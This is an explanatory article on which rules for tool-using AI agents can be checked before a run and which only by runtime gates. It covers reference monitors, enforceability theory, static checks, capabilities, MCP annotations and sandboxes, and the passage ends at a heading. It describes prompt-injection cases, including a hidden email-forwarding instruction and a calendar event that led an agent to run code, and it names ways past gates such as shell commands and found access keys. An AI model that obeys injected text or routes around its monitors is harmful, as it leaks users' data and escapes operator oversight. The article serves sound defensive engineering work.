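# Which agent safety properties can be checked before execution and which only at runtime

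## What a tool-using agent does and when it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools in a loop, using the result of each call to choose the next. The tools let it read files, run programs, send messages or move money. Companies that deploy agents set rules for them, such as a spending limit or a ban on contacting outsiders. An engineer can check some of these rules before the agent runs, by examining its tools and permissions. For others, software has to watch the agent as it runs and step in. Checking a rule beforehand is attractive because it covers every future run and finds faults before they do harm.

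An operator can verify a rule before execution if the rule holds whatever the model outputs. For example, one inspection can establish that an agent has no network access and therefore cannot post to a website in any run. If compliance depends on the particular output, such as the size of a payment, or on what the agent read an hour earlier, the check has to wait for the run. Code that the agent writes falls in between, since an analyser can examine a whole script before its first line executes. Even a perfect observer of a single run cannot check every rule. A safety property, in the strict sense, is a rule whose every violation shows in some finite part of a single run. Rules that something must eventually happen (liveness properties) or that compare several runs (relational properties) do not meet this definition. Rules about the meaning of a text are difficult to check for a different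 reason, which is that software can only estimate meaning. In all these cases, the operator has to enforce a stricter rule than the one intended or accept some errors.

### One run, step by step

A language model only produces text. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the non-model infrastructure that connects a model to the world, including permission systems, logs and sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a program can access).

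*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a description of the sandbox, the user's request and a list of tool definitions, each with a name, a description and a schema for its arguments. The model responds with either a final message to the user or a request for a tool call. In Bolin's example, the request names the tool `shell` and supplies the command `cat README.md` and a working directory. The request is just structured text, so nothing has happened on the computer yet. The harness then executes the command, appends the request and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This can continue for hundreds of calls, until the model responds without requesting another.

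Suppose an office assistant has four tools: `read_file`, `send_email`, `transfer_money` and `delete_file`. Its user types "Pay the printer's March invoice and let them know." The first model output is a request to read the invoice. The harness opens the file and returns its text, a bill for $640 with an account number. The second output is a request to transfer $640 to that account. The harness passes it to the bank and returns the confirmation. The third is a request to email the printer. The fourth is plain text, "The invoice is paid", and the run ends. The sequence of actions (a read, a transfer, an email) is the trace of the run.

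Much of the enforcement happens between the request and its execution. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, describes "hooks", which are functions that the harness calls before a tool runs and that can block the call. The run continues after a blocked call, but the block changes what follows. The harness returns a rejection message in place of the result, and the model typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

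### What the operator fixes and what arrives later

Before a run, the operator chooses the model, the tools, the limits on time and spending, and the permissions. The permissions may be capabilities, which are unforgeable references that each name a resource and carry the right to use it. Some operators also fix a workflow, a graph of which steps may follow which, so that the model decides only the content of each step. The rules are usually set before the run too. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found static policies, defined before deployment, in 8 of 13 research papers and 11 of 14 policy layers in production. None of the production systems generated or rewrote its policy during execution.

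Even the parts of an agent's setup that are in place before a run can change during it. Many agents get tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside services, and Bolin notes that an MCP server can change its list of tools in the middle of a conversation. An inspection of the tool list is therefore valid only until the list changes. Sandbox settings and approval modes can also change mid-run.

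It also matters where the operator puts a rule. A rule in the prompt is an input to the model, and the model may fail to follow it. The rule may also be lost in long runs, because the harness replaces older messages with a summary when a conversation nears the limit of what the model can take in. Anthropic warns that specific early instructions may not survive this. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* reports an internal test with 60 prompts, 45 of them adversarial, in which the safety rules existed only as prompt instructions and the violation rate was 26.67%. This is one company's benchmark, published alongside a product that addresses the problem, but the advice drawn from it is common. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, also calls authorization by prompt insufficient and recommends an external, deterministic check before the tool executes.

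Everything else arrives during the run: the model's outputs, the arguments of each call, the tool results, the time of day, and the user's approvals and changes of mind. The $640 figure, for example, came from a file and was not in the assistant's configuration.

Files, web pages and emails often contain text by strangers, and the harness puts that text into the same prompt as the user's request. In a prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by writing text into content the agent will read, to redirect the agent. In an example from Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, Jordan asks an agent to read new emails each morning and process what it can. Sasha sends an email with "instructions for assistants" to forward all incoming mail to an outside address and keep quiet about it. The model may then request that the mail be forwarded. Microsoft points out that a malicious tool server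 can hide the same sort of instruction in a tool's description. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes harmful sequences of individually ordinary calls, and an injected instruction can steer an agent into such a sequence.

A safe check does not rely on the model behaving well. *Agenra* (2026), a language and monitor for authorizing tool calls, is designed this way, so its monitor has to block forbidden calls even when the agent proposes them deliberately.

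### Three moments for a check

An agent can first be checked before deployment, when an engineer can analyse the tool list, the permissions, the workflow graph, the text of the rules and the enforcement software without time pressure. A static check covers every possible run of the thing it examines and finishes before that thing executes.

The next opportunity for a check comes when the agent submits code. Instead of requesting one call at a time, the office assistant might write a twenty-line script that opens every invoice in a folder and pays each one. The full script exists before any of it executes, so an analyser can follow every path through it. This check is static with respect to the script, though it takes place during the agent's run.

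The last time to check an agent's action is when it requests an individual call. A gate is a runtime monitor that receives each requested call, with its actual arguments, and allows or blocks it before it takes effect. It can also record what has happened so far.

A static check and a gate can use different information. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), which founded much of the theory, Schneider observed that a mechanism that only monitors the steps of a run cannot predict later steps or determine what other runs were possible. Compilers and theorem provers work from a representation of the whole program, so they can establish facts about all its executions. But they lack the details of any particular run, so an analysis done in January cannot determine how much the assistant will have sent the printer by noon on 3 March.

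Research covers these moments unevenly. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies, including 15 that check before execution, 8 that check at runtime and 6 that analyse the trace afterwards. Trace analysis helps auditors but comes too late to prevent harm. Most of the 15 need a finite workflow specified in advance, which an agent that picks its next step freely from a list of tools does not have.

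The word "pre-execution" causes a lot of confusion. Data443's *Controlling AI Actions* markets a proxy that intercepts an agent's actions as a "pre-execution control layer". Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, also calls a gate "pre-execution", although its decisions depend on the history of actions already carried out, and Ng and colleagues list permission gates among mechanisms that act before execution. Google Cloud calls much the same arrangement a "runtime gate", while Microsoft describes a "runtime governance layer" that evaluates calls before execution. Both descriptions are accurate, since a gate acts before the call and during the run. But a buyer who takes "pre-execution" to mean "verified in advance" will expect too much, because a gate doesn't check a call until the agent requests it. A check that needs the actual arguments or the history of the run is a runtime check, even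 if it is sold as "pre-execution".

### Eight rules for the office assistant

Suppose the company that runs the assistant wants it to obey these rules.

- **R1.** The assistant never deletes a file.
- **R2.** A human approves every payment before the assistant makes it.
- **R3.** The assistant sends no email after it has read a confidential file.
- **R4.** The assistant pays at most $1,000 a day to any one recipient.
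- **R5.** No confidential content reaches an address outside the company.
- **R6.** The meeting times the assistant offers do not depend on why a slot is busy.
- **R7.** No personal data goes to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
- **R8.** A receipt eventually follows every payment.

Several of these rules are close to what companies already deploy. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* gives three typical rules: a ceiling on the amount of a transfer, a list of permitted tools for each task, and a prompt to the user before any deletion. R4 is slightly stricter than a ceiling on each transfer, since four transfers of $300 to the same recipient would each pass a $1,000 limit but together break the rule. Ray's example of an email and payments assistant has a similar daily cap, with a trusted clock to determine when the day begins. The example also includes a rule closely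 related to R7, and Ray discusses a counterpart of R8 in which a confirmation must eventually follow each payment.

R3 is the oldest rule in the set. Schneider used "No Send after FileRead" to illustrate how a two-state monitor can enforce a rule. R3 and R5 are both meant to stop leaks, but they forbid different things. An assistant that reads the salary file and then emails a lunch order to the canteen breaks R3 but leaks nothing. If the user pastes a confidential paragraph into the request, forwarding it to a supplier breaks R5 even though the assistant has read no file.

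As an example of R6, suppose a colleague emails to ask for a meeting and the assistant can read the user's calendar. The assistant is allowed to reveal that Tuesday at ten is taken. But suppose it offers Tuesday afternoon if the morning entry is a dentist's appointment, and only the following week if the entry is a hospital stay. The colleague can then learn something about the entry from the time offered, even though no email mentions it.

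### The reference monitor

Whichever rules the company adopts, it needs a mechanism that enforces them reliably. The usual standard for such a mechanism dates from a study for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) identified the main obstacle as the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who writes programs to take control of the machine. It proposed a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. One can picture the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each resource, and entries such as "read" or "write".

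Anderson set three requirements. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch it off. It must always be invoked, because any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard. And it must be small enough to analyze and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) equates this last requirement with being capable of proof. The study showed that a commercial system of the day, running on a Honeywell computer, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but programs called on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement suspended. Treating the operating system as the monitor did not meet the requirements either,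 because it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

In an agent, the model takes the place of the untrusted program, and the gate in the harness is the natural candidate for the monitor. Ng and colleagues therefore ask that every interaction between model and world pass through the harness. In practice, some interactions bypass it. *Kairos* (2026) points out that monitors at the tool-call layer see only the actions an agent declares. If the declared action is "run this script", the script's network activity may never reach the gate, so *Kairos* places its monitor at a lower level, where data enters and leaves the machine. Codex has a related gap. According to Bolin, its sandbox covers its built-in shell tool, but tools from MCP servers have to supply their own protection.

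The other two requirements are no easier to meet. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) presents a gate that checks every tool call without using a language model and decides from a single string, which makes it about as small as a monitor can be. Its developers concede that it is only partly tamper-proof and that an adversary can evade its text-pattern matching. A small gate is easier to verify, but even a verified one may miss calls it should block. Google Cloud instead uses a language model to interpret rules written in plain English. Such a gate can handle a far wider range of rules, but nobody can analyse a large language model completely, so it falls short of Anderson's third requirement.

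Even a monitor that met all three would depend on the information people gave it. Anderson excluded user identification, physical security and whether the hardware works correctly from the concept. *Agenra*, whose compiled core has machine-checked proofs, lists comparable assumptions for agents. The application must correctly describe what each tool does, classify data sources and issue approvals. If an attacker has corrupted the company's address directory, the monitor will apply its lookup rule correctly and still approve a message to the wrong person. A monitor also can't enforce R4 if the company forgot to write it down.

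## What enforcement theory says about checks before and during a run

Even a monitor that meets all of Anderson's requirements cannot enforce some rules, because no finite part of a single run can show that the agent broke them. Static checks are limited because, for many simple rules, no algorithm can work out in advance whether an arbitrary program will comply. Computer scientists established these limits for ordinary programs, mostly between 2000 and 2012. The limits on monitors apply to agents almost unchanged, but a well-known comparison between monitors and static checks does not carry over.

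### Safety, liveness and relational rules

R3 forbids the office assistant from sending email after it has read a confidential file. If the assistant breaks R3, it does so at the moment it sends the email, and nothing it does afterwards can repair the violation. R3 is therefore a safety property. Formally, a property is a safety property if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a run that satisfies it.

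R8 requires a receipt to follow every payment eventually. Suppose the assistant pays the printer and then takes a hundred other actions without sending a receipt. It could still send one as its next action, so an observer cannot yet conclude that it has broken the rule. R8 is a liveness property because every finite sequence of actions can be continued in a way that satisfies it. Many rules combine a liveness property with a safety property, such as "A receipt follows every payment and never comes before it." Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) note in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* that any rule about single runs can be split this way.

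R6, the rule about meeting times, is a relational property. Neither offer in the calendar example, Tuesday afternoon or the following week, breaks it alone. Detecting the leak requires comparing the run with the dentist's appointment to the run with the hospital stay. Schneider points out that removing some of a program's possible runs can never make it break a safety property but can make it break a relational one. For example, if an assistant picks between the two times at random, whatever the entry, its offers reveal nothing. If a monitor then blocks the Tuesday offer whenever the entry is a hospital stay, it only removes possible runs, but a colleague who gets the Tuesday offer can now rule out a hospital stay.

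### What a monitor of a single run can enforce

In Schneider's theory, a monitor checks each action just before it happens and either allows it or stops the program. A rule must meet three conditions for such a monitor to enforce it. First, the rule must be expressible as a test *p* that accepts or rejects each run without reference to any other, because the monitor observes only one run. Second, once *p* rejects a sequence of actions, it must reject every continuation, because the monitor cannot observe future actions and the program might stop before they make the sequence acceptable. Third, *p* must reject every bad run after finitely many actions, because the monitor has to intervene at some point.

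In symbols, let σ stand for a run, τ for a finite sequence of actions, τσ for τ followed by σ, and σ[..i] for the first i actions of σ. The conditions are:

- A program obeys the rule exactly when p(σ) is true for every run σ of the program.
- If p(τ) is false, then p(τσ) is false for every σ.
- If p(σ) is false, then p(σ[..i]) is false for some i.

R6 fails because no test of single runs can express it. R8 fails however the company writes the test. If *p* rejects a payment that has no receipt yet, it must keep rejecting after the receipt arrives. If *p* accepts the payment for as long as a receipt might still arrive, it never rejects an endless run in which none does. Only safety properties meet all the conditions, so they are the only properties a monitor of this kind can enforce. Under the theorem, several monitors watching the same program together enforce all of their rules, so the company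 can write separate small monitors for R3 and R4 instead of one large one.

Schneider describes each such rule with a security automaton, a machine that has a set of states and accepts certain actions in each. His automaton for "No Send after FileRead" has two states. It starts in "no file read", where it accepts any action. A file read moves it permanently to "file read", where it accepts everything except a send. The monitor stops the program before it takes an action that the current state does not accept. To adapt the automaton to R3, the company only has to narrow the trigger to confidential files and the forbidden action to email. A morning's work might go as follows.

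| Requested action | State before the request | Decision | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the printer's invoice | No confidential file read | Allow | No confidential file read |
| Email the printer | No confidential file read | Allow | No confidential file read |
| Read the salary file | No confidential file read | Allow | Confidential file read |
| Pay the printer $640 | Confidential file read | Allow | Confidential file read |
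| Email a lunch order to the canteen | Confidential file read | Block | Confidential file read |

Schneider's monitor would end the run at the blocked email, while an agent's gate lets the run continue. Schneider considered letting the run continue and found that this option makes no additional rules enforceable.

Connecting the automaton to real actions is harder. The automaton captures R3 only if "email" covers every way the assistant can send one. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep inside it, and that whoever writes the automaton has to find them all. For example, an assistant that can run shell commands could send mail without calling `send_email`.

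### Deadlines and actions a monitor cannot prevent

A company might try to make R8 enforceable by adding a deadline, such as "within ten minutes". The new rule is a safety property, since a violation shows as soon as ten minutes pass without a receipt. In Schneider's own example, about access to a shared resource, "nobody waits forever" becomes a safety property when it is changed to "nobody waits longer than a set number of seconds".

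Even so, a monitor that can only stop the program cannot enforce a deadline measured in clock time. It can halt the assistant just before the ten minutes are up, but the deadline will still pass. The monitor can enforce a deadline measured in actions. If the rule allows at most five actions between a payment and its receipt, the monitor can halt the assistant after the fifth. This prevents a violation, but it also means the receipt never goes out.

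*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) turns this observation into a general test. It divides actions into those that a monitor can prevent and those that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. For example, a monitor can enforce a rule that forbids logins for three time units after a failure, because it can refuse the login even though it cannot prevent the failure or the passing of time. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units, because that rule is broken by a clock tick, which the monitor cannot prevent. In general, a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when every violation comes from an action that the monitor can prevent, provided that a program complies before it has taken any action and that an algorithm can tell which sequences of actions are still acceptable.

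By this test, R4 is enforceable even though its daily cap depends on the clock, because only a payment can break it. R2 also passes because a monitor can refuse a payment until a human approves it, even though it cannot make anyone approve. The ten-minute deadline for receipts fails the test.

Basin and colleagues also showed that a computer can apply the test to any rule written as a finite-state automaton and, if the rule is enforceable, build a monitor for it. Automata with an unlimited stack of memory can express more rules, but no algorithm can always decide whether those rules are enforceable.

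### Monitors that hold back or add actions

Schneider's monitor can only accept an action or stop the program. Ligatti and colleagues studied a stronger monitor, the edit automaton, which can also suppress an action or insert one of its own. They require it to be sound, meaning that every run visible to the outside world obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that it preserves runs that already obey the rule. A gate's misses are failures of soundness, and its false blocks are failures of transparency.

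An edit automaton can enforce more properties than Schneider's monitor because it can hold back a program's actions while reporting to the program that they succeeded. For example, it can enforce the rule that a program that does anything must eventually make an audit entry. Schneider's monitor can't enforce this rule because it is a liveness property. The edit automaton holds back every action until the program makes the entry, then releases them all. If the entry never comes, none of the actions takes effect. Databases handle transactions in a similar way.

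The technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do, so the monitor keeps reaching points at which it can release what it has held back. R8's wording leaves open whether it qualifies. If one receipt can cover all payments so far, every receipt is a point of release. But if each payment needs its own receipt, payments and receipts can overlap forever. The assistant might pay A, pay B, send A's receipt, pay C, send B's receipt, and so on. Every payment gets its receipt, but after the first payment at least one receipt is always outstanding. Ligatti and colleagues give the same pattern, with a program opening and closing resources, as an example of a liveness property that is not a renewal property.

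Agents face a more basic obstacle, which is that a monitor cannot simulate an action if the program needs a real response from outside. Ligatti and colleagues point out that it cannot simulate sending an email, wait for the reply, and then decide that the email should not have been sent. Payments have the same problem if the bank confirms a transfer only after moving the money. Ray proves that no gate in front of irreversible tool calls can enforce a rule like R8.

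Inserting actions is more promising. Khoury and Hallé (2018) refine the division between preventable and observable actions in *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* by separating a monitor's ability to block an action from its ability to insert one. They class sending an email as an action a monitor can block but not insert. However, a receipt is easier to insert than most email because its contents are standard. If the harness has access to the mail account, it can send a receipt from a template as soon as the bank confirms a payment, without waiting for the model. Compliance with R8 then depends on ordinary software and a working mail server. This slightly reduces transparency, since the customer gets two receipts if the model also sends one.

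### What a static check can decide

In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) compared monitors with static checks. They modelled programs as Turing machines, the standard mathematical idealisation of a computer, and asked which rules a checker can settle for every program in finite time. These rules are the decidable properties of programs. For example, a checker can decide whether a program stops within 100 steps. The program can read at most 100 symbols of input in that time, so the checker can simulate 100 steps on every possible input of that length. Whether a program eventually stops is the halting problem, which is undecidable because no algorithm can solve it for all programs.

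Rules of the form "the program never does X" are undecidable too, and R1, which forbids deleting files, has this form. Given any program Q that deletes nothing, we can write a new program that runs Q and then deletes a file. The new program breaks R1 exactly when Q stops, so a checker that could decide R1 for every program could solve the halting problem. A monitor avoids this difficulty because it only has to check whether the program is about to delete a file, not whether it ever will.

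The result rules out an algorithm that gives the right answer for all programs. The company may still be able to verify R1 for the office assistant, because it has only one program to check and can choose its design. If the harness contains no code that can delete a file, a short inspection may be enough.

For programs not designed with the check in mind, checkers usually enforce a conservative approximation, a stricter rule that they can decide. Hamlen and colleagues illustrate this with the halting problem. To guarantee that programs eventually stop, a checker can admit only those that stop within 100 steps. Every program it admits complies with the original rule, but it also rejects harmless programs that need 101 steps.

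Monitors also rely on approximations. Schneider notes that monitors meant to prevent information leaks enforce a stricter rule, which implies that there is no leak. At the extreme, a stricter rule permits nothing. The company could guarantee R3 by removing the email tool, or R8 by forbidding payments. But a conservative approximation must be stricter than the original rule, and the five-action deadline for receipts is not stricter than R8. An assistant that pays and then stops meets the deadline but breaks R8.

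Hamlen and colleagues observe that some rules are undecidable for code alone but decidable for code accompanied by a proof of compliance. In proof-carrying code, the supplier attaches such a proof to the program, and the recipient's checker only has to verify it.

### Rewriting a program before it runs

Schneider had shown that monitors cannot enforce some safety properties because they cannot control the passage of time. Hamlen and colleagues found other safety properties that monitors cannot enforce, and concluded that Schneider's conditions give only an upper limit on what monitors can enforce. For example, a monitor that can intervene only by stopping a program cannot enforce a rule that the program must never stop.

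A monitor may also detect a violation too late to prevent its effects. Suppose a service lends a resource to one program at a time and cannot take it back. Each program announces when it has finished, and the service then lends the resource to the next. The rule is that these announcements must be true. A monitor can detect a false announcement when the program uses the resource again, but by then another program may be using it too. To prevent this clash, the monitor would have to determine at the time of the announcement whether the program will ever use the resource again, which is undecidable. The rule still satisfies Schneider's conditions, because a test for use after release eventually identifies exactly the programs that break it.

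Their paper also covers a third method, program rewriting, in which software modifies a program before it runs. The rewritten program must always obey the rule. If the original already obeyed it, the rewritten program must also be equivalent to the original, under the designer's definition of equivalence.

Program rewriting can enforce some rules that no monitor can. For example, suppose an untrusted program can list a directory containing a file whose existence is secret, and the rule requires the program to behave exactly as it would if the file were not there. This is a relational property because it compares the program's behavior with and without the file. A monitor that ran two copies of the program side by side, one with the file and one without, might have to wait forever to find out whether they agree, because the copies can reach the same result by different steps. A rewriter changes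 the listing operation so that it leaves out the secret file. This prevents the program from reacting to the file and preserves its behavior if it would have ignored the file anyway, so the rewriter never has to determine whether the original program broke the rule.

The same approach suits R6. The company can change the calendar tool to return "busy" without a reason. The assistant then has nothing to base the forbidden distinction on, unless it can read the reason elsewhere. Hamlen and colleagues prove that rewriting cannot enforce the rule that a program must stop on at least one input.

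### When the program includes a language model

One theorem in the paper seems to make static checks redundant in principle, because a monitor can enforce every rule that a static check can. In the proof, the monitor runs the static analysis when the program loads and stops the program at once if it fails. Hamlen and colleagues still see practical reasons to prefer static checks, which do not slow the program down and never leave a half-finished computation to undo.

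The theorem assumes that the monitor can read the program. In the formal model, the first event of every run is a complete description of the program's code. Hamlen and colleagues acknowledge that monitors in practice have made only superficial use of this information. They add that if a static check receives the source code and a monitor receives a version missing some information, each may be able to enforce rules that the other cannot. Engram and Ligatti likewise conclude in *Through the Lens of Code Granularity* that runtime mechanisms generalise static ones only when they have access to the code. They note that monitors with access only to events cannot in general enforce relational properties precisely.

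A check can establish more with both the code and the actual inputs than with either alone. Engram and Ligatti give the example of a Java method that writes to a file and closes it only if a number is below 10. Without knowing the number, a static check has to report a possible fault. A check at the moment of the call, when the number is 5, can establish that the method will close the file.

An agent's gate usually has access to the inputs but not the code, and a record of tool calls contains little information about the software that produced them. The theorem therefore does not apply to agents with such gates, and some static checks can establish things that the gate cannot. For example, a static check of the harness can determine whether every tool call passes through the gate, but the gate cannot, because a call that takes another route never appears in its record.

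Access to the model would hardly help, because its behaviour comes from billions of numerical weights, which do not spell out instructions that an analyser could follow. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026) states flatly that program analysis yields nothing useful about the model, although it does about the scripts that an agent runs. Complexity theory gives this claim some support. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can determine if any input makes a transformer encoder accept. Encoders are close relatives of the networks that generate text. The question is undecidable for the idealised encoders common in theoretical work. It becomes decidable with fixed-precision arithmetic, which real computers use, but no algorithm can solve some cases in polynomial time.

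The formal model of Hamlen and colleagues suggests a way around this, although they were not writing about language models. Their programs read an input tape containing everything that becomes known only during execution, such as user input and the outcomes of random choices. A language model's outputs can go on the same tape. The program to verify is then the harness alone, and a static guarantee means that the harness obeys the rule for every possible sequence of model outputs, tool results and user messages. The proof needs no assumption about how the language model was trained or whether an attacker has misled it. This application to agents is an inference from the 2006 model, not a theorem in it, but several recent agent designs use the same idea.

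Metere studies skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents, and treats the model as an adversary that can output anything the harness's tool-call format allows. A filter maps each call to one of the permissions the skill declares, such as reading files, or to a refusal. With ten permissions, each call has 11 possible outcomes, so a sequence of eight calls has 11⁸, or about 214 million, possible forms. A computer can check all of these, but not every text a model might write in eight turns.

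*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) also places the language model outside the program. It formally represents the model's outputs as part of a single external sequence, together with random numbers, clock readings, human decisions and the order in which several agents act. *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (2026) proves by induction that a set of security conditions holds throughout any finite run, even with an adversarial model. The starting state satisfies the conditions, and a solver (software that tests logical formulas) checks each new action against them. The proof assumes that every action passes through the monitor and that the system faithfully translates the agent's intended actions into formal terms. The second assumption is strong when those intentions start out in ordinary language.

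For the office assistant, an engineer can verify R1 in this way by reading the part of the harness that turns requests into actions. If no branch of that code can delete a file, no text from the model can cause a deletion. Adding a shell tool would invalidate this result, because the model could then output a command that deletes a file. For R2, the engineer has to show that the harness contacts the bank about a payment only after recording a human approval for it. The approval happens during the run, but the engineer can prove beforehand that the harness always waits for it.

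Treating the model as arbitrary input is itself a conservative approximation, because it allows for outputs the real model would never produce. If the harness has no payment limit, the assistant fails the check for R4 even if the model has stayed under the cap in a million runs, since an output requesting $5,000 is possible. The check must also allow for the model producing no output. Metere identifies the model's freedom to refuse to act as the one gap the static methods leave, and relies on a runtime check at the end of the session to catch refusals. A static guarantee for R8 is therefore possible only if the harness sends the receipts itself.

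R6 requires more care because a model's output can depend on what is in its prompt. The engineer has to prove that the reason for a busy slot never gets into the prompt, by showing that the model receives exactly the same text in any two runs that differ only in that reason.

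## Limiting what an agent can do by the permissions it is given

The most direct way to guarantee R1, the ban on deleting files, is to give the assistant no way to delete them. This applies least privilege, the computer security principle that each program should get only the permissions its task requires. The office assistant has a `delete_file` tool, so the company has to remove it. That may not be enough, because another component might give the assistant the ability to delete files during the run, or one of its remaining tools might delete files as a side effect.

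### Capabilities

*Early Capability Architectures* credits the word "capability" to Dennis and Van Horn of MIT, who introduced it in 1966 in a design for computers that run several people's programs at once. In that design, the operating system keeps a list for each computation. Each entry points to one resource, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it, for example read but not write. The computation refers to a resource by the position of its entry in the list, so it has no way to refer to a resource without an entry.

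The object-capability model applies the same idea to the parts of a program. In *Robust Composition*, Miller (2006) developed it to let separately written programs cooperate without damaging one another. Objects in this model are units of code and data that can act on each other only through references. An object's authority comes only from references it has from the start, receives from objects it is already in contact with, or gets by creating new objects.

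This gives a short proof of R1. Suppose nothing the assistant can reach at the start, directly or through other components, can delete a file. Anything the assistant receives later comes from a component it could already reach, and anything it creates can use only the references the assistant has. So neither the assistant nor anything it can reach ever gains the ability to delete a file, however long the run and whatever the model outputs. The proof has to cover everything reachable, not just the assistant's own tools. If the assistant can message a filing agent that has `delete_file`, it can get a file deleted by asking that agent.

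The proof also requires that the assistant cannot forge a reference. A model can write the name `delete_file` whether or not the tool exists, but this is harmless if the harness looks up every name in the assistant's own list and rejects any that are missing. The name then works like the position number in the 1966 design. Passwords and access keys are riskier because anyone who has the text can use them. An assistant that finds a storage key in an old email and can send web requests gains a permission nobody meant to give it.

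Another requirement is the absence of ambient authority, meaning permissions that a program has because of the account it runs under rather than because of any reference it holds. Agent tools often depend on ambient authority. A typical `read_file` takes a path as plain text and opens the file with the permissions of the harness's account, so this single entry in the tool list lets the assistant read every file that the account can. If the account can also delete files, a flaw in any tool could expose that ability. Some programming languages can exclude ambient authority from agent-written code by tracking capabilities in types.

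Finally, the engineer needs a correct account of what each tool does. A tool called `archive_file` might copy a file and then delete the original. A `save_file` tool that overwrites an existing file destroys the old contents without deleting the file, and the company has to decide whether R1 covers that. The engineer can read the code of tools the company wrote, but may have only the server's description of tools that run on someone else's server.

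### What servers declare about their tools

An MCP server can annotate each of its tools with a display title and four yes-or-no fields. The Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) reviewed these annotations in a March post.

| Annotation | What it indicates | Assumed if the server leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool does not modify its environment | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may destroy something and not only add to it | Yes |
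| `idempotentHint` | A client can safely repeat the same call | No |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside parties or content | Yes |

The defaults are cautious, so a client should treat an unannotated tool as one that might delete files. Many servers provide no annotations, and clients differ in how strictly they apply the defaults.

A server can also give a tool false annotations, such as marking it read-only when it deletes files. The Model Context Protocol specification of November 2025 therefore requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from trusted servers. *Class ToolAnnotations*, the protocol's reference page for C# programmers, warns that even a tool's descriptive title may be inaccurate, and that clients should never base decisions about using a tool on annotations from an untrusted server.

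When developers first proposed annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use a flag it cannot trust. Basil Hosmer argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers. The maintainers compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. Hints are still useful for deciding when to show a confirmation dialog, their most common use. For anything that needs a guarantee, such as preventing a tool from sending data out, the Model Context Protocol post recommends network controls or sandboxing.

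An engineer verifying R1 should therefore disregard `readOnlyHint: true` on a tool from an outside server. If the company runs the server itself, the annotation is a convenient summary of the code, but the engineer should rely on inspecting the code itself. The Model Context Protocol draft specification also recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call, but it uses "should" rather than "must", so, as with the hints, much depends on the client.

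Few users seem to restrict their tools voluntarily. GitHub offers a read-only mode for its MCP server, and the maintainers say about 17% of users turn it on. It is unclear from this figure whether the others needed to write data or left the default in place. According to the post, developers of autonomous agents find confirmations a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, while corporate users want more annotations than currently exist. Removing permissions also prevents an agent from doing some legitimate tasks. For example, an assistant without `delete_file` cannot delete duplicate invoices when asked.

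### Broad tools and sandboxes

A short tool list can still permit almost anything. An assistant whose only tool is a shell can delete files, send email and download more programs. A general tool for web requests is nearly as broad, because many online services accept deletions and payments as web requests. Even a request to fetch a page can carry confidential text in the address. An engineer can learn little from an accurate description of such a tool, because what the tool does depends on its arguments.

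Researchers have demonstrated an attack on an agent that had a calendar tool and a tool for running code on the user's computer. According to the maintainers, the attacker put instructions in the description of a Google Calendar event. The agent read the event through the calendar server and used the code tool to carry out the instructions. The maintainers consider the code tool the decisive part of the attack, whether it came through MCP or was built into the agent.

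Even narrow tools can be dangerous in combination. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instructions, fetch private data and send it to the attacker. Whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on the agent's other tools, so the engineer has to assess the whole set, and can do so before the run. Removing any one of the three prevents this type of attack. The office assistant has all three, because it reads the company's files, receives email from strangers and can reply to them. Without outgoing email, it could not violate R5 (no confidential content to outside addresses) by email, but it also could not tell the printer that the invoice is paid.

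If the assistant needs a shell, the company can run it in a sandbox. The operating system then controls which folders a program can read or change and which network addresses it can contact, whatever command the model writes. To uphold R1, the company can make its document folders read-only inside the sandbox and provide a separate scratch folder for temporary files. It would have to exempt the scratch folder from R1, which forbids deleting any file. An engineer can check the sandbox settings before the run.

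Such a check covers only what runs inside the sandbox, which in Codex excludes tools from MCP servers. An outside server with its own login to the company's file store could delete documents that the shell can only read. Similarly, if the network settings permit a site where anyone can upload files, an agent can leak data without contacting a forbidden address.

### The confused deputy

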